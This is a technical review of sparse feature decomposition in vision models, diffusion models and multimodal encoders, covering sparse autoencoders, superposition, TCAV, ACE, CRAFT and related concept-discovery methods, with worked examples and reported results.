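# Sparse feature decomposition in image classifiers, diffusion models and multimodal models

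## How a vision model's activations are split into sparse features

Sparse feature decomposition is a method for studying what a trained neural network represents. Each layer of the network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and often no one can say what a single number means. The method rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as stripes or a horse's head. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns the dictionary from the larger network's internal numbers.

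A *feature* is one direction in the dictionary together with its coefficient, the weight it gets in the sum. A *concept* is a property a person can name, such as "striped" or "horse". A feature the method finds may match a concept, part of one, or nothing that anyone recognises.

Sparse feature decomposition began with images, long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained an algorithm to reconstruct pieces of natural photographs from a few basis patterns at a time. The learned patterns resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian primary visual cortex, in that they were small in extent, oriented, and selective for structure at a particular scale. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied the case most relevant to SAEs,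 in which the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The elements of such a code overlap and many combinations of them yield the same image, so the algorithm selects among the combinations by favoring those with few active elements.

Interpretability researchers applied the same procedure to a network's activations instead of photographs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used it on a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Other researchers brought the procedure back to vision, where methods for finding concepts inside a classifier already existed.

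### What an activation is

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or part of an input. The architecture determines what counts as a part.

A convolutional classifier slides small filters across the image, so each layer produces a grid whose cells each hold one number per filter. The numbers in one cell form an activation, and averaging over the grid gives a single activation for the whole image. Each filter's output passes separately through a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call each of these outputs a neuron.

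A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch becomes a vector, the patch token, and the layers update all the tokens in parallel. Attention moves information between tokens, a small network called an MLP transforms each token separately, and both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Most vision transformers also have a CLS token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch. It gathers information about the whole sequence through attention, as *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021) describes. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer and classified images from the CLS token. Its experiments also showed that averaging the patch tokens works about as well, given a different learning rate, so the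 CLS token is largely a convention. Training an SAE on CLS tokens yields one set of coefficients per image, while training it on patch tokens yields one set per patch, so each coefficient has a location in the image.

Many vision transformers are used as encoders, for the vectors they produce rather than for a class label. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so images and text share one space. CLIP can then classify a photograph by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", whose vector is nearest to the photograph's. SigLIP is similar but uses a different training loss. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained without captions or labels. One copy of the network learns to fill in masked patches and to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy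 that receives a different crop of the same photograph. CLIP's features can be compared with words in the shared space, but DINOv2 has no text encoder, so names for its features must come from another source. Multimodal language models usually feed the tokens from such an encoder to a language model alongside the text tokens.

A diffusion model, which generates images, has more places to collect activations. A text encoder, in some systems CLIP's own, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. A second network starts from random noise and, guided by those vectors, repeatedly estimates what noise to remove. Each pass is called a denoising step. For this second network, older systems use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image grid and then enlarges it again, while many newer ones use a diffusion transformer, which works on patch tokens. Most systems denoise a compressed version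 of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Each activation in the denoising network therefore has a layer, a position in the image and a denoising step. At the same layer and position, the vector can be very different when the image is mostly noise than when it is nearly done.

*D-Scope* (2026) studies two diffusion transformers that generate an image in a single pass, so the denoising step does not vary. Each activation is a list of 1,152 numbers from the residual stream, and the dictionary has 18,432 directions, 16 times as many.

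### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that in an ideal image classifier, each neuron would fire for one visual property, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog snout. Some neurons do behave this way, such as the well-studied curve detectors in the early layers of the classifier InceptionV1. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) includes this unrelatedness in its definition, so a neuron that fires for both the outside and the inside of a shop would not qualify as polysemantic.

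The case for reading single coordinates is even weaker in a transformer's residual stream. Nothing in the architecture acts on one coordinate of that space at a time, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next weights, and have an identical model with different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space lacks a *privileged basis*. The neurons of a convolutional network do have one because each neuron has its own nonlinearity, which encourages properties to line up with neurons but does not force them to.

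The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles may be slightly off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. Reading along one direction then also picks up a little of the properties on neighbouring directions. This interference is a small problem when each property is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because neighbouring properties are seldom present together.

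*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which a single number *h* carries two properties. The presence of A adds 1 to *h* and the presence of B subtracts 1. Each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. A is read as ReLU(*h*) and B as ReLU(−*h*). This readout is right unless both are present, which happens with probability *p*². They then cancel, and both look absent. The readout therefore misses a share *p*/(1 − *p*) of each property's variance, or about 5% at *p* = 0.05. The best linear readout misses half of the variance however rare the properties are. So two properties can fit in one dimension if they are rare and the readout is nonlinear.

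Networks learn such arrangements during training, at least when they are very small. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU. When the properties were nearly always present, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

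A polysemantic neuron in a real model is not necessarily a sign of superposition. If two properties are stored at right angles, one per neuron, and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties, even though the properties still don't overlap and no information is lost. Polysemantic neurons also arise in toy networks that have more dimensions than they need. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Under either explanation, dictionaries should look for features among directions rather than neurons, but the explanation affects how many directions to expect.

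### The linear representation hypothesis

Looking for directions at all rests on a further assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a concept as a fixed direction in activation space, and the degree to which the concept is present as the distance along that direction. If ρ₁(x), ρ₂(x) and so on measure how strongly each concept is present in an input x, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the directions, the activation is roughly their weighted sum:

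h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + ρ₃(x)·w₃ + …

This is an empirical claim and it can be false. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, attach two consequences to it: the projection of an activation onto the direction should track the strength of the concept, and adding the direction to the activation should shift the model's behaviour accordingly. They also separate a strong version, on which every concept is best represented this way, from a weak version, on which some are. The weak version has good support, since simple linear classifiers and single-direction edits work for many concepts. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models lay out the days of the week and the months of the year on circles in a two-dimensional plane, and exchanging those planes between inputs changes the models' answers. A single direction cannot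 hold a circle. (Whether the circles are basic, or the by-product of several correlated directions pressed together, is still in dispute.)

The hypothesis also runs two different claims together. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, pull them apart. One is about structure, and it comes to three conditions:

- There are many more directions than dimensions (the dictionary is overcomplete).
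- Any two directions are close to a right angle.
- Only a few directions are active in any one activation.

The other claim is that each direction means something to people. The three structural conditions don't guarantee this. Someone could check them without seeing an image, and a dictionary could satisfy them all even if nobody could name any of its directions.

Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs on patch tokens from DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP. Every SAE accounted for between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations. A language model then described features in words, and they tested how well the descriptions predicted where in an image the features would fire. But the average correlation stayed below 0.44 in every configuration. They acknowledge that the captioning model used to put the image patches into words may explain some of the shortfall. In several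 dictionaries, the measure of overlap between directions also reached its maximum of 1, which means that at least two of the supposedly near-orthogonal directions were practically the same.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) outputs a sum of directions for any input, including activations whose real structure is curved, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence for the hypothesis that activations are sums of directions.

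### The sparse autoencoder

Write *h* for an activation with *n* numbers and d₁ … dₘ for the directions in the dictionary, called atoms, each of length 1. There are more atoms than dimensions, *m* > *n*. The dictionary equation is

h ≈ ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where ĥ is the reconstruction, *b* is a constant offset, and nearly all the coefficients *z* are zero. The number of non-zero coefficients is called L0.

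Classical sparse coding searches for the best coefficients afresh for every *h*, which is too slow for millions of activations. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder that produces all the coefficients in one pass:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

The matrix *W* has one row of weights per feature, and *c* holds one bias per feature. The dictionary equation is the decoder. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the atoms to make the following loss small, averaged over a large stock of activations:

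loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which is the total size of the coefficients multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher sets. Penalizing L0 would be more direct, but L0 is a count that does not change when a nonzero coefficient changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The atoms need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms, without making the coefficients sparser.

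Templeton and colleagues decomposed Claude 3 Sonnet's activations using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

### An example by hand

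Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colour as an illustration, and their three atoms are convenient for a calculation. In a space of two dimensions, let

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.866)
- blue = (−0.5, −0.866)

Each has length 1, and they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. Suppose the network represents an orange, made of 1 part red and 0.5 parts green. With no offset, its activation is

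h = 1·(1, 0) + 0.5·(−0.5, 0.866) = (0.75, 0.433)

Neither of the two numbers is "the red" or "the green".

Now look for the non-negative code that minimises the loss above with λ = 0.1. Working it through gives red 0.9, green 0.4 and blue 0, so L0 is 2. The reconstruction is

ĥ = 0.9·(1, 0) + 0.4·(−0.5, 0.866) = (0.70, 0.346)

It differs from *h* by (0.05, 0.087), a vector of length 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. The loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.14. The true code, 1 and 0.5, has no error, but the penalty makes its loss 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The slightly wrong code therefore has the lower loss. This bias towards small coefficients is called shrinkage.

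Setting the green coefficient to zero and decoding again gives 0.9·(1, 0) = (0.9, 0), a pure red. Both coordinates change, although only one feature was edited. Alternatively, one can subtract only the green part, 0.4 × green, from the original activation, which gives (0.95, 0.087). This keeps everything the dictionary failed to capture, but it also leaves 0.1 × green, because shrinkage had made the green coefficient too small.

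The three atoms in this example add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three to any code leaves the activation unchanged. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, a dark red with 1/3 part red has the same activation as a salmon with 1 part red and 2/3 part each of green and blue. White also has the same activation as black. A sparsity limit of at most two active colours gives every activation only one code, but salmon and white can then no longer be expressed.

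The calculation above searched for the code, but an encoder computes it in one pass. To give the correct value for red in any mixture of two colours, red's row of weights would need a zero dot product with both the green and blue atoms. But the three atoms sum to zero, so the row's dot product with red would also be zero. A one-pass encoder can therefore be right for the combinations that occur often, but must be somewhat wrong on others.

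### Five ways of enforcing sparsity

The common variants of the SAE share the decoder and differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and charges for the size of the rest, which causes shrinkage.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest values for each activation and sets all others to zero, so *k* caps L0 and size costs nothing.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, *k* per activation on average, so that a crowded image patch can use more features than a patch of sky.
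- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, below which the value becomes zero and above which it passes unchanged, and penalises L0 itself by means of an approximate gradient.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which usually select values as BatchTopK does, train nested dictionaries, in which the early atoms must also rebuild the activation without help from the later ones.

The Matryoshka design reduces gaps in when broad features fire. Sparsity favors using one narrow feature in place of two broad ones, so a broad feature can fail to fire on inputs that a narrow one covers. The Matryoshka design counters this by training the early atoms to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. Shi and colleagues report that in a small language model, this cut the rate of such gaps from 0.49 to 0.05 in a test with words' first letters, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

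The choice among the simpler variants seems to matter little for reconstruction on vision encoders. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionary methods on 600,000 embeddings from each of four image-text models, including CLIP and SigLIP. TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK all beat the older methods at equal sparsity, with BatchTopK slightly ahead. *D-Scope* uses L1, TopK and JumpReLU versions on its diffusion transformers. Its TopK version sets *k* = 64, so at most 64 of 18,432 features describe each token.

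### From features to concepts

Training with these losses produces a set of atoms and an encoder, but no names for the features. A person or another model names them afterwards, typically by looking at the images on which each feature fires most strongly and describing what they have in common. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, stress that features need not match human concepts. In their example, an SAE may represent a bird's striped belly with one feature for the stripes and another for the belly region, so only the two together identify the concept. Two concepts that tend to occur together can also share a single feature.

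The field's inconsistent terms obscure whether the learned features match the model's own. Papadimitriou and colleagues call the learned directions "concepts", and Chiaburu and colleagues treat "feature" and "concept" as synonyms. Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for a structure that does correspond to a concept. Shi and colleagues call the coefficients "latents", because recovery is supposed to establish that they are the model's own features. A study they cite supports this caution. People looking at the inputs that score highest along a *random* direction found a coherent pattern about as often as they did for trained neurons.

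## Concept discovery in image classifiers

Concept discovery means searching a trained network for concepts without a predefined list. Researchers applied it to image classifiers years before they trained SAEs on these models, and several of the older methods solve the same mathematical problem as an SAE under different constraints.

The usual way to explain a classifier's decision is a saliency map, a heatmap that marks the pixels with the most influence on the class score. It shows where the classifier found evidence, but not what that evidence was. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". A heatmap highlights part of the picture but does not explain the mistake. The paper's method traced it to two concepts: dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people often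 wear to clear snow from a driveway.

People also misread saliency maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained classifiers on photographs with a word written at the bottom. They then tested the classifiers on photographs without the word to see whether each one relied on the picture or the word. Fifty people tried to work this out from saliency maps. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

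Another option is to choose a concept, such as stripes, and measure how much the classifier depends on it. This method can't find a concept that nobody thought to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" in the classifier Inception-V3 was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. They checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. Someone choosing concepts to test could easily have left out jerseys.

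### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. They then treated every neuron in a convolutional layer as if it were trying to outline one of these concepts:

1. Run all the images through the network and record each neuron's grid of values.
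2. For each neuron, find the threshold that its values exceed at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Divide the number of pixels that lie in both the marked region and the concept's label by the number that lie in either, with both counts summed over the dataset.

The result of the division is the intersection over union, or IoU. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This is a lenient cut-off. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, the label covers 200, and 20 pixels are in both, the IoU is 20/280, or about 0.07. The neuron passes although four fifths of what it marks lies outside the label. (Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.)

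The most informative experiment in "Network Dissection" tested whether neurons are special directions. It applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The rotation does not reduce accuracy, because the next layer can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a coordinate fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with neurons, as expected of a layer with a privileged basis.

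Neurons are still not necessarily the best directions to interpret, because Network Dissection scores them one at a time and so misses any concept spread over several. It also can't identify a concept that is missing from Broden. Its labels fit less well in early layers. Human raters accepted 71% of them in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but 37% in its first. For descriptions written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%, respectively. Later tools such as CLIP-Dissect and MILAN automated the naming, but Chiaburu and colleagues point out that these either still need a prepared set of concepts or produce broad descriptions not tied to a location in the image.

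### Testing a direction learned from examples

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method by Kim and colleagues, represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space instead of a single neuron. It starts from a set of images that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets at one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1.

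The next step measures whether the network's output depends on that direction. For a picture *x* of a zebra with activation f(x), let *h* be the function that the remaining layers compute from the activation to the zebra score. The directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves a little towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Suppose four pictures have derivatives of 2, 0.1, 0.1 and −3. The score is 0.75, although on average a step towards stripes lowers the zebra score, since only the signs count.

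Even a random set of images yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores tracked what the classifiers relied on. In two standard classifiers, stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines, and the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more advanced grade had a fairly high TCAV score for mild disease. This is consistent with the model's errors, as it often graded mild cases as moderate.

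TCAV is still in use, and much of the later work on it concerns the instability of its scores. *GCAV* (2025) shows that they vary widely between layers of GoogLeNet, and that in one layer every tested concept scores high for "zebra". *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reviews findings that the vector for a concept also changes with the example images and with where in the image the concept appears. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) trace part of the instability to the counting of signs, because a tiny change in a derivative near zero can flip its sign. They replace this abrupt switch with a smooth function. This does not fix another problem, described in *ICON decomposition* (2026), which is that a concept's score includes the contributions of any concepts correlated with it. If striped things in the example photographs usually stand on grass, the score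 for "striped" will include some of the contribution of grass.

### Clustering image segments

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted to find concepts without having a person pick them. Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), works on one class at a time. It cuts 50 images of the class into segments at three resolutions, giving about 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures. ACE enlarges each segment to the classifier's input size, runs it through the network, and sorts the activations into 25 groups with the clustering algorithm k-means. It keeps the 40 segments closest to each group's centre, discards groups that come from only a few images, and ranks the remaining groups by TCAV score.

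The groups made sense to people. Participants asked to spot the odd one out among six images succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with concepts that humans had labelled. When they described a group in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym. The classifier also depended on the groups. Removing the five most important ones from images it had classified correctly made it misclassify more than 80% of them. For 20 of the 100 classes, it recognised most images made up of only a few important segments scattered on a blank background.

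ACE sometimes splits what looks like one concept into several. It put wavy, calm and shiny sea in three separate groups, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently. A more basic limitation is that k-means puts every segment in exactly one group, even when the segment shows two things.

### Factorising the activations of crops

The method in *CRAFT*, short for Concept Recursive Activation Factorization, lets one piece of an image contain several concepts. It takes the images that the classifier *assigns* to a class, whether rightly or wrongly, because the aim is to explain the classifier and not the labels. It cuts them into rectangular crops, and averages each crop's activations over the grid. The result is a table **A** with one row per crop and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then approximates **A** by a product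 of two smaller tables, **U** and **W**, whose entries must all be zero or positive:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

The columns of **W** are directions in activation space, and each row of **U** lists how much of each direction a crop contains.

A made-up example with three channels shows what the factorisation does. Take four crops from photographs of chainsaws:

| Crop | Activation | Coefficient of direction 1 | Coefficient of direction 2 |
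|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 3, 1) | 2 | 1 |

NMF can reproduce the activations exactly with two directions, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Crop 4, for example, is 2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 1). Apart from rescaling, no other pair of non-negative directions fits all four crops exactly. If crop 1 shows only a saw blade and crop 2 only a tree trunk, a person would call the directions "blade" and "trunk".

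Without crop 1, the blade never appears without the trunk. The directions (4, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 1) then fit the remaining three crops just as well, with crop 3 equal to half the first direction plus half the second. The first direction would now represent a blade in front of a trunk. NMF solutions are generally not unique, and separating concepts that always occur together does not improve the fit.

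To analyse a new image, one keeps **W** fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that give the smallest squared error. Fel and colleagues also worked out how to differentiate through this step, so a heatmap can show where each concept appears in the image.

A direction may describe the activations well and still have no effect on the class score. Suppose the final layer computes the chainsaw score by multiplying the three channels by 1, −1 and 1 and adding the results. One unit of blade adds 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 to the score, and one unit of trunk adds 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the trunk contributes nothing even though it is present in crop 4. CRAFT measures importance by multiplying the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and recording how the output varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of that variance that would remain, on average, if all the other coefficients were held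 fixed. In the example, the index is 1 for the blade and 0 for the trunk.

CRAFT is called "recursive" because it splits groups of crops that make no sense to a person into narrower groups. Classifiers merge the different appearances of a class in layers closer to the output, so one direction in a late layer may cover several things. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that direction and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. In a test with crops, both experts and laypeople picked the narrower group as the better fit about 75% of the time.

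CRAFT also did well in a test of whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. People studied a classifier's predictions along with explanations, then predicted its output on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations. On a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, compared with 1.34 for the best saliency method and 1.15 for ACE. On fossil and modern leaves, it scored only slightly higher than saliency maps, 1.15 to 1.13. On two species of fox, it scored 0.87, so people did worse with the explanations than without them, and no other method helped either.

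### Clustering, PCA, NMF and SAEs as one problem

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE, CRAFT and their relatives all carry out dictionary learning. Each looks for a coefficient table **U** and a dictionary **V** that make the squared error ‖A − UVᵀ‖² small. They differ in what they allow **U** and **V** to be:

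- k-means, as in ACE, permits one atom per activation, with a coefficient of 1.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be at right angles.
- NMF, as in CRAFT, requires atoms and coefficients to be non-negative.
- An SAE limits the number of non-zero coefficients and has a neural network compute them.

The choice of constraint changes how the four crops are decomposed. The best division into two clusters puts crop 4 on its own and groups the pure blade, the pure trunk and the weaker mixture together, because k-means depends on the size of an activation as well as its direction. PCA without centring reconstructs all four crops exactly. But its leading direction has only positive entries, so its second direction, which is at right angles to the first, must have a negative entry. No image could produce that second direction by itself in a layer whose activations are never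 negative.

Fel and colleagues measured k-means, PCA and NMF on ten ImageNet classes, using the second-to-last layer of three classifiers. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of zero coefficients | Change in dictionary between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

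PCA has the lowest reconstruction error, as theory guarantees, but its dictionary changes most when the images change. NMF is nearly as accurate and its dictionary is much more stable, so the paper recommends it as the compromise.

The framework also covers concept importance. Saliency methods, which measure how the output responds to changes in pixels, can be applied to the coefficients in **U** to measure how it responds to changes in concepts. The derivative in TCAV and the Sobol index in CRAFT are two cases, and Fel and colleagues derived seven more. They proved that when only a linear layer remains before the output, four of the methods are optimal by three standard tests, such as how fast the class score falls as concepts are removed in order of importance. One of the four multiplies each coefficient by the derivative of the class score with respect to it. With the weights used above,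 it gives the blade in crop 4 an importance of 2 × 1 = 2, which is the amount the blade adds to the score. A Sobol index instead measures a share of variance, which is never negative, so it can't distinguish a concept that supports the class from one that counts against it.

Importance scores for individual images can also explain individual errors. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in about 90% of images, and the classifier labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel.

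### What a sparse autoencoder adds

ACE and CRAFT learn a small dictionary for each class. An SAE learns one large, overcomplete dictionary from the activations of all classes, so animal classes can share a feature for fur. The SAE's encoder also avoids the optimisation problem that CRAFT has to solve for each new image. Unlike NMF, an SAE accepts activations with negative entries, such as those in a transformer's residual stream.

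These advantages don't show up in reconstruction. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared SAEs with k-means, PCA and a variant of NMF on patch tokens from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The dictionaries were trained on ImageNet and compared with the labels of ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled objects. SAEs were no better than the other methods at balancing reconstruction error against sparsity, even though k-means had 16,384 clusters and used only one per patch. But SAE features matched the labelled concepts better.

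SAEs also have drawbacks. Their atoms can lie far from any activation the network produces, whereas a k-means centre is an average of real activations. SAE features also aren't labelled by class, so finding which of several thousand matter for "lemon" is a separate step. The dictionary is also harder to reproduce. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) stress in *Ablating Archetypes* that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features.

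### The missing curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 was a natural choice for testing SAEs because earlier researchers had studied its neurons one by one and struggled to interpret the polysemantic ones. Each of its curve detectors responds to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no detector.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained L1-penalized SAEs on the five early layers. The dictionaries had twice as many atoms as dimensions in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in the last two (mixed3a and mixed3b). Most positions in an image, such as those in the background, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations.

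In mixed3b, the SAE found features that closely matched the known curve detectors and others that filled the gaps between them. Gorton established this with drawn curves of many orientations and radii rather than relying on top-activating photographs. The new features responded strongly at orientations where no neuron did. To assess features in general, Gorton looked at photographs sampled from ten levels of activation between zero and the maximum, since the photographs that activate a feature can look much more consistent at high activations than at lower ones.

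One neuron in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the two single-curve features were stronger. Shrinkage alone would have weakened all three, so Gorton was probably right. The result also means that the sparsity penalty helped determine whether the neuron appeared to represent two concepts or three.

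Gorton presents these results as examples rather than a systematic survey, and the tests examine what activates the features, not how the features affect the classifier's output. InceptionV1 divides mixed3a and mixed3b into parallel branches, and to save computing, Gorton trained the SAEs for these layers on only one branch each. A later SAE trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most concentrated features, among which curve detectors were disproportionately common, had only about 80% of their positive weight in the branch Gorton first studied. The single-branch dictionaries must therefore have missed features, though the curve detectors they found remain valid. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work with TopK SAEs and also gave examples of features spread across layers.

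### Features of an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested how the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) affect a classifier's output. Sharma trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. The network's final stage represents each image as a 7 × 7 grid, with 768 activations at each position. The SAE had 8,192 features and explained 99.8% of the variance in these activations.

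Sharma picked eight features that looked interpretable, including one for business jet windows and one for the struts between a biplane's wings. None was perfectly clean. For example, a feature for rear landing gear also fired on the engine region. The 50 patches that activated this feature most strongly all came from Boeing 737s.

For the 50 strongest patches of each feature, Sharma then either blurred the image around the patch or set the feature to zero across the whole grid. The averages over the eight features were:

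| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the 3 × 3 cells around the patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 × 3 cells elsewhere in the image | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.00 | 0% |

The features fire on regions that matter to the classifier, but a saliency map could also have shown that those regions matter. Blurring nine cells removes everything in them, including any other active features. Setting the feature itself to zero is a more direct test, and it had a small effect, though a larger one than for a random feature. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft family is distributed over many features and positions. If so, removing one feature understates the importance of the concept. Removing groups of related features would test this explanation.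 The eight features were chosen by hand from 8,192 for how interpretable they looked and for their variety, so the rest of the dictionary may behave differently.

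## How image patches differ from text tokens

Researchers developed most SAE methods on language models, where each activation belongs to a word or part of a word. There is no obvious reason to expect an image patch to have as few properties as a word.

### How many features a patch needs

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of a CLIP image encoder that cuts each image into 49 patches. They found 300 to 700 active features per patch token, compared with an average of 20 to 50 per token in SAEs that other people had trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Patches near the centre of the image had more active features than patches at the edge, even in the last layer. Unlike the patches, the CLS token had about as few active features as a text token in early layers, but the number rose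 sharply around layers 6 and 7.

Joseph and colleagues take the gap as a sign of fundamental differences between vision and language processing. But L0 also depends on how one trains the SAE. Theirs had an L1 penalty and 49,152 features, 64 times the width of the activations. In their results for the outputs of CLIP's MLPs, changing only the penalty weight changes L0 by a factor of about five to ten:

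| Layer | Penalty weight | Active features per token | Active features on the CLS token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 57 | 3 | 89% |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 598 | 36 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 368 | 31 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 1,841 | 1,285 | 98% |

With the stronger penalty, layer 0 comes close to the GPT-2 figure.

A very wide dictionary can also inflate the L0 count, because it has room for many nearly identical atoms. The L1 penalty depends on the total size of the coefficients, not their number, so it doesn't discourage splitting a coefficient between two such atoms. A coefficient of 0.8 on one atom, or 0.4 on each, gives nearly the same reconstruction and the same penalty, but L0 is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

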